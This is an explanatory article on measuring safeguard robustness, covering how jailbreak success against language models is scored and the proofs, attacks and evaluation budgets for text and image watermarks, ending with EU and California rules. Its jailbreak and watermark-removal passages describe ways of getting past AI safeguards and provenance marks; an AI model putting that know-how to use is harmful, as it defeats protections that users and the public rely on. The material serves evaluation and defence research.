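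Many papers had reported jailbreak success rates near 100%, but when Souly and colleagues scored 37 jailbreaks for the usefulness of the answers, only two averaged above 0.5 on GPT-4o. One reason is that the jailbreaks that most reduced refusals also tended to make answers worse. This happened even with a model that had no safety training and so was unlikely to refuse, and when GPT-4o answered harmless exam questions altered in the same ways. An altered request can therefore get past the safeguard without getting the answer that the original request sought.

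If an attacker can try every jailbreak, the best result for each request is a better measure of robustness than the average jailbreak's score. These best results averaged between 0.95 and 0.99 on the three models tested, so by that standard the models had almost no robustness, even though most individual methods scored low. The scores are also weak evidence of added danger, because Souly and colleagues chose questions that anyone with internet access could answer within an hour.

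Usefulness scoring has since become common, but the scorers still differ. *JailMeter* (2026) argues that StrongREJECT's scores are affected by irrelevant material that jailbreaks leave in the answers. Its own scorer first extracts the parts relevant to the original request, and the paper reports 97.27% accuracy on its own benchmark. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) then tested six scorers, including JailMeter, on the same two sets of human-labelled answers. JADES, which splits a request into weighted sub-questions and scores the answer to each, did best overall, and HarmBench and StrongREJECT also did well.

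A scorer that is accurate on average can still rank two attacks wrongly. If an attack truly succeeds on a share $\alpha$ of requests, the measured success rate is

$$\alpha\cdot\mathrm{TPR}+(1-\alpha)\cdot\mathrm{FPR}$$

where TPR is the share of real successes that the scorer recognises and FPR the share of failures that it counts as successes. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) points out that these error rates can differ between attacks. Suppose attack A succeeds 40% of the time and attack B 30%, and the scorer recognises 90% of the successes of both (all figures invented). If B's failures are long, confident and empty, the scorer might accept 40% of them, but only 5% of A's. It would then report 39% for A and 55% for B.

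As with image metrics, picking the best of many attempts makes such errors more likely. With a false positive rate of 2% and independent errors, the chance of at least one false success in 37 attempts is $1-0.98^{37}$, or 53%. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* therefore recommends checking a scorer again on the answers it selects, even if it has done well on individual answers.

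## What can be proved about watermarks, and under which definition?

Researchers have proved that certain watermarks survive every attack in a defined set. They have also proved that, under certain assumptions, no watermark can survive every attack. These results are compatible because they apply to different sets of attacks.

Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Watermarks in the Sand*, call a watermark weak if it resists only specified changes, such as those within some edit distance or norm. They call it strong if no attacker with realistic computing power can remove it without clearly lowering the quality of the output. Let $p$ be the prompt, $x$ the marked output and $Q$ a quality score from 0 to 1. The two definitions permit different attacked outputs $x'$:

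$$\text{Weak: } d(x,x')\le\varepsilon\qquad\qquad\text{Strong: } Q(p,x')\ge Q(p,x)$$

The strong definition lets the attacker replace $x$ with any $x'$ that answers the prompt equally well, regardless of the distance between them. If the prompt asks for an essay, the attacker may produce any essay on the topic that would get the same grade, even if it shares no sentence with the original. This is the rule in the invented dog example that allowed any equally good picture of the subject.

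### Edit distance for text

Golowich and Moitra (2024), in *Edit Distance Robust Watermarks via Indexing Pseudorandom Codes*, proved a guarantee of the weak kind. Their detector almost certainly finds the watermark after any mix of insertions, deletions and substitutions, up to a fixed share of the text's tokens, even if an adversary chooses where to make them. It almost never flags text written without the secret key. Nobody without the key can efficiently distinguish watermarked output from unwatermarked output, however many samples they see.

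The proof assumes that certain functions look random to any efficient algorithm even though they depend on only a few bits of their input. It also requires a large vocabulary and enough entropy, which measures how unpredictable the model's choice of each token was.

The scheme tolerates edits to a share of the text of order $\alpha^2$, where $\alpha$ is proportional to the entropy rate, the text's entropy as a share of the maximum possible. It embeds an error-correcting code in the choice of tokens. The model can follow the code only where several tokens are plausible, so the generated text preserves only about a share $\alpha$ of the code. An adversary can aim every edit at the passages where several tokens were plausible. If those passages make up a share $\alpha$ of the text, editing a share $p$ of the whole text damages a share $p/\alpha$ of them. Detection requires $p/\alpha$ to stay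 below the preserved share of the code, which is about $\alpha$, so $p$ can be at most of order $\alpha^2$.

Golowich and Moitra give no number for the constant, but the conditions of their general theorem limit it. For an entropy rate $h$, they require $\alpha<h/6$ and $p<\alpha^2/24$, so $p$ must be below $h^2/864$. Even in completely random text, where $h=1$, that permits fewer than one edit per 864 tokens, yet they consider replacing 5% of words with synonyms a low bar for an attacker. The same conditions require a vocabulary of more than $10^{44}$ tokens, even with a code only 100 symbols long, so the guarantee applies to no existing language model. Nobody tuned these constants for practice, and the watermark may survive far more editing than the proof covers.

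*Improved Pseudorandom Codes from Permuted Puzzles* (2025) removes the vocabulary requirement, so two symbols are enough. The tolerated share of edits drops from roughly $\alpha^2$ to $\alpha^7$, and the detector's running time grows steeply as entropy falls. For $\alpha=0.1$, ignoring constants, the tolerated share drops from one token in 100 to one in ten million.

A robustness proof can also use a metric other than edit distance. *A Certified Robust Watermark For Large Language Models* (2024) measures changes to the tokens' embeddings and to their order. Replacing a word with a synonym that has nearly the same embedding uses up little of the change the proof allows, though it counts as a full edit under edit distance.

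### An L2 radius for images

*Certifiably Robust Image Watermark* (Jiang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) adapts randomised smoothing, which certifies classifiers using noisy copies of an input, to watermark detectors. Its detector adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ to many copies of an image, decodes each copy and takes the median share of correct bits. An attacker who changes the image by an L2 distance below $R$ cannot push this median below the original $\Phi(-R/\sigma)$ quantile. For $R=\sigma$, that is the 16th percentile, so the detector still finds the watermark after any such change if at least 84% of the noisy copies originally passed the detection threshold. This holds even if the attacker knows the decoder's parameters and the hidden message. A similar bound limits the forging of watermarks.

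The certified radius R is small. Jiang and colleagues use $\sigma=0.1$, 10,000 copies and 99.9% confidence, which together cap $R$ at about 0.32. If colour values run from 0 to 1, raising every value in one of their 128-by-128-pixel images by 1/255 is an L2 change of 0.87, and a regenerated picture with a PSNR of 30 dB is 7.0 away from the original. In tests, the smoothed detector still found nearly every mark after heavy JPEG compression, while the ordinary one missed about a quarter, but the proof doesn't cover compression as such.

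A better proof could not extend the radius far if the mark has to be invisible. The detector must not flag the clean original, so the certified radius cannot exceed the distance between the original and the marked image. For an image of this size and a mark at 40 dB, that distance is 2.2. A fainter mark lowers this limit.

Jiang and colleagues assume the attacker has full knowledge. *Provably Secure Diffusion Watermarking Against Removal Adversaries with Batched Detector Access* (2026) instead considers an attacker who can submit batches of images to the detector. One step of the proof shows that neither the marked images nor the detector's answers reveal a secret part of the scheme. The proof treats changes above and below an L2 threshold separately, so it still depends on a norm.

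### The impossibility theorem

Zhang and colleagues make two assumptions about the attacker:

- The attacker can compute the quality score $Q$, at least up to the quality of the model's own outputs.
- The attacker has a source of small random changes, each with some minimum chance of preserving quality. Chains of such changes connect all the good outputs, and a long enough chain "mixes", meaning that its end point no longer depends on its starting point.

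Under these assumptions, every watermark has an efficient attacker who needs neither the key nor any knowledge of the scheme. If the detector's false positive rate is $f$, this attacker obtains an unflagged output at least as good as the original with probability about $(1-f)/2$, or 45% for $f=10\%$. The factor of one half appears because the theorem assumes good connections only among outputs of at least median quality. Extending that assumption to nearly all outputs raises the probability to almost $1-f$, the highest possible.

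The proof relies on the detector's false positive rate. For any fixed text, at most a share $f$ of the possible keys may lead the detector to flag it, which limits how often it flags writing by people who never used the model. After enough random changes, the distribution of the output depends only on the quality score and the source of changes, neither of which involves the key. The detector is then no more likely to flag the output than a text written without the key. The argument doesn't depend on how the scheme hides its mark, so it also covers future schemes.

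### Why the theorems don't conflict

One watermark can satisfy both kinds of theorem. Once a chain of changes has mixed, the output may share nothing with the original except the prompt, which puts it far outside any edit limit or L2 radius. Zhang and colleagues state that they don't study attackers limited by a distance, and that resisting them may be possible. Golowich and Moitra say they target "honest" or "lazy" editors, such as a student short of time, and accept that a determined attacker could train an unmarked model.

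Which definition matters depends on what the watermark is for. A news agency that wants to trace copies of a particular article needs only a weak watermark, because a different article of equal quality isn't a copy. A school that wants to detect machine-written homework needs a strong one, because a student can hand in any essay good enough to earn the grade.

### Can an attacker judge quality?

Zhang and colleagues argue that checking an answer is easier than producing one, so a model that writes good answers can also grade them. They tested this by attacking three text watermarks, using a much weaker model to make the changes. After the attack, the average detection score fell below the level that 5% of unmarked texts exceed. GPT-4 rated the texts, with no human raters, and strongly preferred the original only 7 to 9 percentage points more often than the attacked version.

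In *Sandcastles in the Storm*, Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues (2025) asked people to compare 795 altered texts with their originals, then tested how well automatic judges predicted the answers. The best judge, a version of GPT-4o trained for the task, had an F1 score of 77.4%. People thought about a quarter of the alterations it approved had reduced the text's quality.

They then tested three watermarks against seven sources of changes, using a cheaper judge. On average, the attacks removed the watermark from 26% of texts. People reviewed a sample of these successes and rated 60% of them worse than the original texts, which reduced the average success rate to about 10%.

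The 10% is an average over all sources of changes, but an attacker would choose the most effective one. Changing one sentence at a time removed the SIR watermark from 75% of texts, and 13 of the 20 that people reviewed had kept their quality, which gives a success rate of 49%. The best rates against the other two watermarks were 23% and 18%. These rates are rough estimates because people reviewed at most 20 texts for each. Harel-Canada and colleagues also accept that better judges could make the attacks more effective, and their judges date from early 2025 or before.

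The theorem can still apply to program code, even though a perfect quality score for code cannot exist. *Disappearing Ink* (2025) points out that no algorithm can decide, for every program and every specification, whether the program meets the specification. But an attacker has to check only one program, and some rewrites preserve a program's behaviour by design. The main result of *Disappearing Ink* is that such rewriting, known as obfuscation, breaks a common family of code watermarks.

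### Are the good answers connected?

Harel-Canada and colleagues also tested whether chains of changes mix. They took two answers to the same prompt, altered one up to 1,000 times, and asked a language model which answer the result came from. If the chain had mixed, the model could only have guessed. Llama-3.1-70B answered correctly in 98.8% of 4,555 tests, and stronger models resolved the rest.

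The chains were therefore far from mixed. Mixing is sufficient to remove a watermark, but it may not be necessary. In the same study, a quarter of the texts lost their marks even though altered texts could still be traced to their source. A story can lose the word choices that carried the mark and still keep the plot that identifies it.

The good answers may not all be connected by small changes. Harel-Canada and colleagues imagine turning *Star Wars* into *The Lord of the Rings* in small steps. The stories halfway between would probably be muddled, so a strict quality limit would rule them out and separate the good answers into groups. A watermark could in principle exploit this by letting the key choose the group, for instance by choosing the plot. Small changes would then never remove the watermark. Larger changes, such as rewriting the whole document, might move the text to another group,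 but they require a more capable model.

### Prompts with few good answers

If a prompt has exactly one good answer, the attacker has nowhere to go, but the model can't mark the answer either. A similar limit applies when there are only a few. Suppose a prompt has $N$ good answers, and the detector may flag each of them for at most a share $f$ of keys. The chance that a random key marks any good answer at all is then at most $Nf$. A model that gives only good answers and has a detection rate of $t$ therefore needs

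$$N\ge\frac{t}{f}$$

For a detection rate of 99% and a false positive rate of 1%, the prompt needs at least 99 good answers.

A long text can also be predictable in most places. *Can we Watermark Low-Entropy LLM Outputs?* (2026) shows that a watermark can withstand arbitrary edits to a fixed share of a text only if there is enough entropy across a fixed share of the whole output. If the model had a choice of words in only one short passage, an adversary could concentrate all the edits there to remove the watermark. However, the entropy needed to watermark a text also gives an attacker more unmarked alternatives of equal quality.

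### Regeneration and lost information

Some theorems about image watermarks depend on the mark being faint. *Invisible Image Watermarks Are Provably Removable Using Generative AI* (2023) proves that regeneration removes any watermark that changes the image by only a limited L2 distance. This limit applies to the watermark encoder rather than the attacker. Regeneration adds noise to the image and then rebuilds it. Enough noise makes marked and unmarked images statistically hard to distinguish, and later processing can't recover the information the noise destroyed. The theorem doesn't cover marks that change what the picture shows, but those marks are no longer fully invisible.

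*When Denoising Becomes Unsigning* (2026) gives a rate for this loss. Let $\epsilon$ be the typical L2 distance between versions of an image that carry different messages, and $\bar\alpha$ the share of the original signal's power that remains after noising. With $r=\bar\alpha/(1-\bar\alpha)$ as the ratio of signal to noise and $C$ as a constant, the information that the noisy image $Z$ holds about the message $M$ is limited by

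$$I(M;Z)\le C\,r\,\epsilon^2$$

If $\bar\alpha$ falls from 0.5 to 0.1, the bound shrinks by a factor of nine. *Editing Away the Evidence* (2026) derives a similar bound and uses it to show how often any decoder must fail. Neither paper offers much experimental support, since one labels a table of results "hypothetical" and the other labels its tables "illustrative".

Ni, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Information-Theoretic Fragility of Robust Watermarking under Diffusion Editing*, proved that as the noise approaches its maximum, no decoder can do better than guessing. That much noise also erases the photograph, so they assume that the new picture depends on the old one only through high-level content, such as its objects and style. The theorem therefore applies to new pictures with the same content, not to near copies. To produce a near copy, the generator needs more information from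 the marked image, which may include some of the mark.

Their experiments only partly support the theorem. The table shows the results for attackers without access to the decoder. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| Watermark | Bits read correctly | Images with the whole message intact | Bits read correctly in the other images |
|---|---|---|---|
| StegaStamp | 55.1% | 8% | 51% |
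| TrustMark | 57.3% | 12% | 51% |
| VINE | 60.4% | 20% | 51% |

The theorem predicts 50% in the limit, and the averages come fairly close. But the watermarks survived intact in some images and almost vanished in the rest, rather than fading evenly. If each bit of VINE's 30-bit message had an independent 60% chance of surviving, fewer than one image in a million would keep the whole message.

Accuracy fell to 50% for all three watermarks only when the attacker could use the decoder, a case the theorems don't cover. Ni and colleagues tested only one noise setting, so they can't show that accuracy declines as noise increases. They report that the new pictures stayed within about 30 dB of the marked ones, which is hard to reconcile with their description of a generator that rebuilds each picture completely from an empty or neutral prompt. Lu and colleagues had detected one version of VINE in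 91% of regenerated pictures, so the outcome probably depends heavily on how much of the original the generator receives.

An attacker can also regenerate a picture more than once. *On the Information-Theoretic Limits of Latent-Space Watermarking Through Pretrained Generators* (2026) calculates how much of a message survives in a simplified model where all signals and noise are Gaussian. If the signal has variance $\sigma^2$ and each round keeps a fraction $\beta$ of it, the total distortion after $L$ rounds is $2\sigma^2(1-\beta^L)$. For $\beta=0.9$, it grows from $0.2\sigma^2$ after one round to $0.82\sigma^2$ after five. A guarantee against one round with distortion up to a given limit therefore doesn't cover five rounds that each stay within that limit.

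## What does a sound evaluation budget contain?

Proofs and tests of robustness hold only within chosen limits, so those limits need as much thought as the attack. For example, a picture agency might hide a watermark in its photographs to find copies that websites repost without paying. Its evaluators would want to know how often a reposter could remove the mark and still have the agency's photograph.

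### The attacker's purpose and the viewer

Evaluators can't define "the same photograph" until they know what the reposter wants it for and who will look at it. Gilmer and colleagues classify viewers by their relation to the attacker. People watching a pirated boxing match collaborate with the attacker. Someone who sees a harassing picture on social media is neutral. A person near a voice assistant might step in if an advertisement carrying a hidden command sounded odd. Each situation needs its own definition of sameness and its own question for human raters.

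| Who sees or hears the result | What has to stay the same | Question for raters |
|---|---|---|
| A collaborator, such as the viewer of a pirated match | whatever the viewer wants from it | Can you follow the fight? |
| A neutral person, such as a website's reader | the person or scene shown | Is this the same photograph? |
| An opponent who has the original | the appearance | Can you see any difference? |
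| An opponent without the original | a natural look or sound | Does this seem genuine? |
| Nobody, as with malicious software | the function | none; run the program |

The agency's case belongs in the second row because readers don't mind a crop or a slight tilt, but a newly generated picture of the same event isn't the agency's photograph.

A developer can abuse this step by choosing a convenient attacker. If the agency assumed that reposters need flawless copies, it could leave out tilted ones and report a higher figure. Evaluators should test for every plausible attacker's purpose. If they can run only one test, they should use the loosest plausible standard, because a safeguard that withstands a large set of changes also withstands any smaller set inside it.

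### A threshold from human judgements

The evaluators alter 600 photographs in various ways, measure each one's LPIPS distance from the original, and ask people whether the two are the same photograph. Suppose people say yes to 98% of the pairs below 0.2, 91% of those between 0.2 and 0.3, and 60% of those between 0.3 and 0.4. If the evaluators accept an error rate of one pair in ten, they set the threshold at 0.3. They use the error rate for pairs just below the threshold rather than the average for all pairs below it, because attacks tend to produce images close to the distance limit.

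Tilted copies don't fit this rule. Everybody recognises them, but their LPIPS might be 0.5. The evaluators can solve this by listing the permitted movements $T$, such as rotations of up to 10 degrees and crops that keep at least 80% of the picture, and applying them to the original before measuring:

$$d_T(x,x')=\min_{t\in T}d\big(t(x),x'\big)\le\varepsilon$$

$T$ includes leaving the picture unchanged. A copy tilted by five degrees now has a distance near zero, because one of the permitted movements reproduces it. A regenerated picture with different details still has a large distance. In the earlier dog example, no PSNR floor could admit the rotation and exclude the regenerated picture, but this combination can.

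The raters saw only ordinary changes, though, so their 91% approval may not hold for photographs from an attack that searched under LPIPS.

### A metric that the search never used

The evaluators therefore score the attacked photographs with a second metric that the search did not use, such as DISTS. They compare these scores with those of compressed and blurred photographs that have the same LPIPS distances. If the attacked photographs score much worse, the search has probably exploited a weakness in LPIPS, and the threshold allows more damage than the raters approved.

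Similar scores from LPIPS and DISTS are weaker evidence, because the two metrics are built much alike and may share errors. A metric of a different kind makes a better check. A withheld metric is also hard to reuse. Once the attack's designers adjust their settings in response to its scores, they are optimising against it, even if they do it by hand. Keeping the metric secret would prevent this, but then nobody else could repeat the test. A reasonable compromise is to publish the metric after the test and use another one next time.

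### Curves over thresholds and effort

A single threshold hides how close a safeguard came to failing. For each photograph $i$, let $\varepsilon_i$ be the smallest distance at which the attack removed the mark. Then the measured robustness at any threshold is

$$\hat R(\varepsilon)=\frac{\#\{i:\varepsilon_i>\varepsilon\}}{n}$$

Suppose the attack removes the mark from four of five photographs, at distances of 0.05, 0.15, 0.25 and 0.35, and fails on the fifth. Robustness is 80% at a threshold of 0.1, 40% at 0.3 and 20% at 0.4. A reader who disagrees with the agency's threshold of 0.3 can look up the robustness at another threshold, as in the plots in *WAVES*.

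Evaluators who run a separate attack at each threshold can also use the results to check the search. Anything permitted at 0.2 is also permitted at 0.3, so true robustness can't rise as the threshold loosens. If measured robustness rises, the search missed some permitted attacks.

*Semantic Watermarking with Order-Robust Detection over Sub-sentence Units* draws such curves for text, varying the required share of preserved content from 65% to 95%. At each point it uses the attack setting that succeeds most often. This matters because a gentle rewrite may work best when most of the content must survive, and a drastic one when less must.

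The same study also varies the attacker's effort. With only four candidate rewrites at each step, the attacker who had the detector and secret key evaded the study's own watermark on 29.6% of texts, and did so while keeping 90% of the content on about 19%. The largest search raised total evasion to 85.4%, but evasion with 90% of the content kept rose only to 39.7%, so most of the additional evasions lost too much content.

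Curves let a developer quote only the flattering parts, and a buyer still has to make a yes-or-no decision. Naming one main threshold before the test addresses both problems.

### Auditing the successes

Suppose the agency's detector finds the mark in all 1,000 test photographs before the attack and misses it in 400 afterwards. The attack seems to succeed 40% of the time. The evaluators draw 100 of the 400 at random and show raters each one next to its original. In 70 cases the raters say it is still the same photograph. The other 30 satisfy the threshold but are invalid.

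$$\text{attack success}=\frac{400}{1{,}000}\times\frac{70}{100}=28\%$$

With 70 valid cases out of 100, the 95% interval for the valid share is about 60% to 78% (by Wilson's method), so attack success on these photographs is between roughly 24% and 31%. If the 1,000 photographs are themselves a sample of the agency's collection, the interval for the whole collection is slightly wider, about 24% to 32%. Checking 200 cases and finding the same share valid would narrow the interval for these photographs to about 25% to 30%.

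This calculation counts invalid cases as failed attacks. The evaluators could instead remove them from the test, as Bartoldson and colleagues did for CIFAR-10. Removing the estimated 120 invalid cases from the 400 successes would leave 280 successes among 880 photographs, or about 32%. The agency has to say which rule it used, because it could report a robustness of 60% without the audit, 72% if invalid cases count as failed attacks, or 68% if it removes them.

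Counting invalid cases as failures favours the safeguard. The attack stopped as soon as it fooled the detector within the threshold, but a longer search might have found a valid version of the same photograph. The evaluators can test this by attacking the 30 invalid cases again under a stricter threshold. If 12 of them yield valid removals, the valid share rises to 82% and attack success to about 33%.

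The draw has to be random because the 100 successes with the lowest LPIPS would probably include more valid ones than the other 300.

An audit also needs to measure how the safeguard performs without any attack. Fazlija and colleagues count an attack only if the classifier was right about the original, since otherwise an attacker could claim success by leaving the image alone. *Semantic Watermarking with Order-Robust Detection over Sub-sentence Units* has no such condition, and its figures for one existing watermark, SAMark, show why it matters. At a false positive rate of 1%, the detector missed 54.3% of marked texts that nobody had altered. The best sentence-by-sentence paraphrasing had a reported success rate of 44.5%, which is lower than the miss rate with no attack. At a false positive rate of 5%, the detector missed only 13.8% of unaltered texts. The robustness formula is right to count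 such misses as failures, because an unchanged text meets any similarity threshold, but they don't show that the attack works.

### Changes that the safeguard should notice

All the tests so far reward a safeguard for giving the same answer. But suppose the agency also tells readers that any photograph with its mark is genuine. If somebody erases a person from a marked photograph and the mark survives, readers who check it will be told that a fake is genuine. A watermark that gives only a yes or no can't serve both purposes, because the mark should survive this edit for tracing copies but not for proving that a photograph is genuine.

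Evaluators can test for this error by making edits that stay within the attack's threshold but change the right answer. For the agency, the edit might remove a person or swap a flag. For a text filter, it might insert or delete a "not". Raters confirm that the right answer has changed, and the evaluators report how often the safeguard's answer also changes.

Such a test is harder to make thorough than an ordinary attack. Software finds these edits less reliably than people do, as the experiments with handwritten digits showed, and nobody can list every edit that would matter. A good score is therefore evidence of robustness only to the kinds of edit in the test.

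### Queries, computing power and knowledge

The attacker's access can change a result as much as the similarity threshold does. For the watermark proposed in *Semantic Watermarking with Order-Robust Detection over Sub-sentence Units*, the strongest attack without access to the detector succeeded on 10.8% of texts. Under the same content rule and false positive rate, an attacker with the detector and key succeeded about four times as often.

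A sound evaluation budget needs a limit on computing power for each item as well as a total. *WARP* used more than 8,000 hours of GPU time (time on the chips that run such software) for over 2.8 million images, or about ten seconds per image. That is enough to compare many watermarks, but a reposter who wants one valuable photograph can spend hours of computing on it.

Evaluators should also state whether the attacker or the developer moves first. Gilmer and colleagues point out that if the attacker must choose a method before the developer builds the safeguard, the developer can train on samples of the attack's output. A result obtained that way is weak evidence of how the safeguard would perform against an attacker who studies the finished version before choosing a method.

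A test with full access is relevant even when developers keep the key secret and limit queries, because keys leak and a query limit per account doesn't stop someone with many accounts. Reporting one result with realistic access and another with full access shows how much the safeguard depends on secrecy.

### The agency's budget on one page

| Part of the budget | The agency's entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose and viewer | repost a photograph to readers who haven't seen the original |
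| Meaning of sameness | people recognise the same photograph |
| Permitted changes | rotation up to 10 degrees; crops that keep 80%; after alignment, LPIPS of at most 0.3 |
| Settings of the metric | AlexNet version, shorter side 512 pixels, measured from the marked photograph |
| Human evidence for the threshold | 600 pairs; 91% accepted just below the threshold |
| Withheld metric | DISTS, compared with ordinary changes of equal LPIPS |
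| Curve | LPIPS from 0.05 to 0.5, with 0.3 named in advance as the main threshold |
| Detector setting | 0.1% false positives; all 1,000 marks found before the attack |
| Audit | 100 of 400 successes, drawn at random; 70 valid; the rest counted as failed attacks |
| Opposite error | 200 doctored photographs, each confirmed by raters |
| Access | 1,000 queries and one GPU-hour per photograph; method public, key secret; repeated with the key |

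### Raters, model judges and comparability

Human checks of images are rare, but they can cost little. Fazlija and colleagues recommend an 18-minute session at about £9 an hour, which comes to £2.70 for each participant's 100 ratings. At that rate, having five people judge each of the agency's 100 photographs would cost £13.50, plus the platform's fees and the cost of screening out careless raters. Showing that an attack is imperceptible takes many more ratings. Text also costs more to check. Reading two versions of a 300-word article takes two and a half minutes at 240 words a minute, so 500 comparisons would cost about £190 at the same hourly pay, and more if only a doctor or lawyer could judge whether the meaning had changed.

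Raters also disagree, and the rule for combining their answers can decide the outcome. If 80% of people would call an altered photograph the same as the original, a majority of five raters will accept it 94% of the time, but all five will accept it only 33% of the time. Attention checks reduce the disagreement that comes from carelessness, but careful raters also differ on whether a recoloured photograph is the same one. Publishing the individual answers lets readers apply a stricter or looser rule.

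A model judge can rate all 400 apparent successes for very little money. Suppose it approves 300 and rejects 100, and people then check 50 from each group. If they find 42 valid cases among the approved and 14 among the rejected, the estimate is

$$300\times\frac{42}{50}+100\times\frac{14}{50}=280$$

This is again 28% of the 1,000 photographs. The judge alone would have given 30%. If people had checked only the photographs the judge approved, they would have missed the 28 valid cases it wrongly rejected and reported 25%. The interval is still about as wide as without the judge, because this judge is wrong too often to replace many human checks. Such a judge is more useful during development, for discarding attack variants that plainly ruin the picture. It should not guide the search if it will also score the result.

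The most serious drawback of a budget fitted to one picture agency is that its results can't be compared directly with those of other evaluations. RobustBench can rank classifiers because everybody uses the same bound. Evaluators can reduce the problem by adding one result at a standard setting, even an unrealistic one. They can also publish the attacked items, as Fazlija and colleagues did with some 7,000 images and more than 34,000 ratings, so that other researchers can rescore them under another metric or a stricter threshold. But rescoring can overstate robustness, because the attack never searched for the most damaging changes under the new rule.

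### Robustness in the EU AI Act

Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act requires providers of generative AI to mark their output so that software can detect it. The marking must be "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as this is technically feasible". The article refers to the state of the art and technical standards, but doesn't specify a metric, a threshold or a list of changes the marking must withstand. It has applied since 2 August 2026. Systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply, and fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026).

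The details are in the *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published on 10 June. The Code is voluntary, but the Commission accepts it as a way to demonstrate compliance, and companies that don't sign must show that their own measures are adequate. By 18 November, 103 organisations had signed the part for providers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI (European Commission, 2026).

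The Code does list changes. Marking and detection must together be robust to three groups of "typical processing operations", with these among the examples:

- changes in place, such as noise, compression, screenshots and replaced words
- changes of position, such as cropping, rotation, time stretching, paraphrasing and repeated translation
- copies made outside the computer, such as printing and scanning, or playing a sound and recording it

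Detection must also survive local edits, such as blurring a face for privacy.

The Code names kinds of change instead of a distance, so it avoids the worst errors of pixel metrics, which would exclude most rotations and re-recordings. But it doesn't say how strong each change must be. In Liang and colleagues' tests, the text watermark SIR usually survived when 40% of the words were reworded but almost never when 60% were, and a provider could test either strength and call it paraphrasing. Similarly, many otherwise robust watermarks in *WARP* failed at rotation angles that weren't multiples of 90 degrees, so a test with only quarter turns would miss the problem.

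The Code is even less strict about deliberate attacks. Signatories must assess resilience to copying, removal, regeneration and modification of the mark, but they choose which threats are plausible. The Code describes the measurement as the ability to verify whether somebody has tampered with a mark, which suits forged and altered marks. A successful removal leaves no mark to verify, so the relevant figure is the detection rate. The Code covers this in part by requiring the same performance measures as for unaltered content, such as the error rate, but it sets no maximum for that rate. It also doesn't specify how similar an attacked item must be to the original for the attack to count.

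The Code sets out how to comply before common evaluation standards have fully emerged, as Tech Policy Press notes, and signatories may use internal benchmarks and industry practice until the EU's AI Office endorses common benchmarks. Two signatories can therefore both report that their marks are robust after tests with different strengths, attacks and false positive rates. In its July 2026 guidelines on Article 50, the Commission judges solutions by what is feasible and by the state of the art, and expects providers to update them as standards evolve, according to *AI Transparency*, a summary by the law firm McCann FitzGerald.

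Under the Code, if the public may see a system's output, the public must also be able to use its detector, normally for free. Signatories may, however, restrict detectors for plain-text watermarks to verified experts. An evaluation for images or audio that gives the attacker no queries to the detector therefore doesn't reflect systems deployed under the Code. The Code encourages limits on query rates but doesn't suggest a number.

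Most content also needs two marks under the Code, a watermark and digitally signed metadata (information attached to the file). The signature no longer matches if anything it covers changes, while the watermark should survive any change that keeps the content. The marks are judged together under the Code, so a provider passes a test if either one is detected. A screenshot normally doesn't carry over the metadata, so the result depends on the watermark alone.

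### California's act and technical standards

California's AI Transparency Act, passed in 2024 as SB 942, requires large providers to put a hidden disclosure in images, video and audio that is "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove", to the extent technically feasible. A 2025 amendment moved the start date to 2 August 2026, the same day as the EU rules. The act doesn't cover text, and it specifies no metric, threshold or list of changes.

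"Difficult to remove" describes the attacker's effort but not how much of the content must survive the removal, so a court or an evaluator would have to add that condition. The act also requires the disclosure to follow widely accepted industry standards, but that doesn't settle the matter either. When the EU Code appeared, its drafters found established standards for making marks work across systems only for signed metadata, and they called for standards for watermarks. The Code encourages signatories to help create public benchmarks and reference data sets, which could specify the strengths, error rates and similarity tests that both laws leave open.
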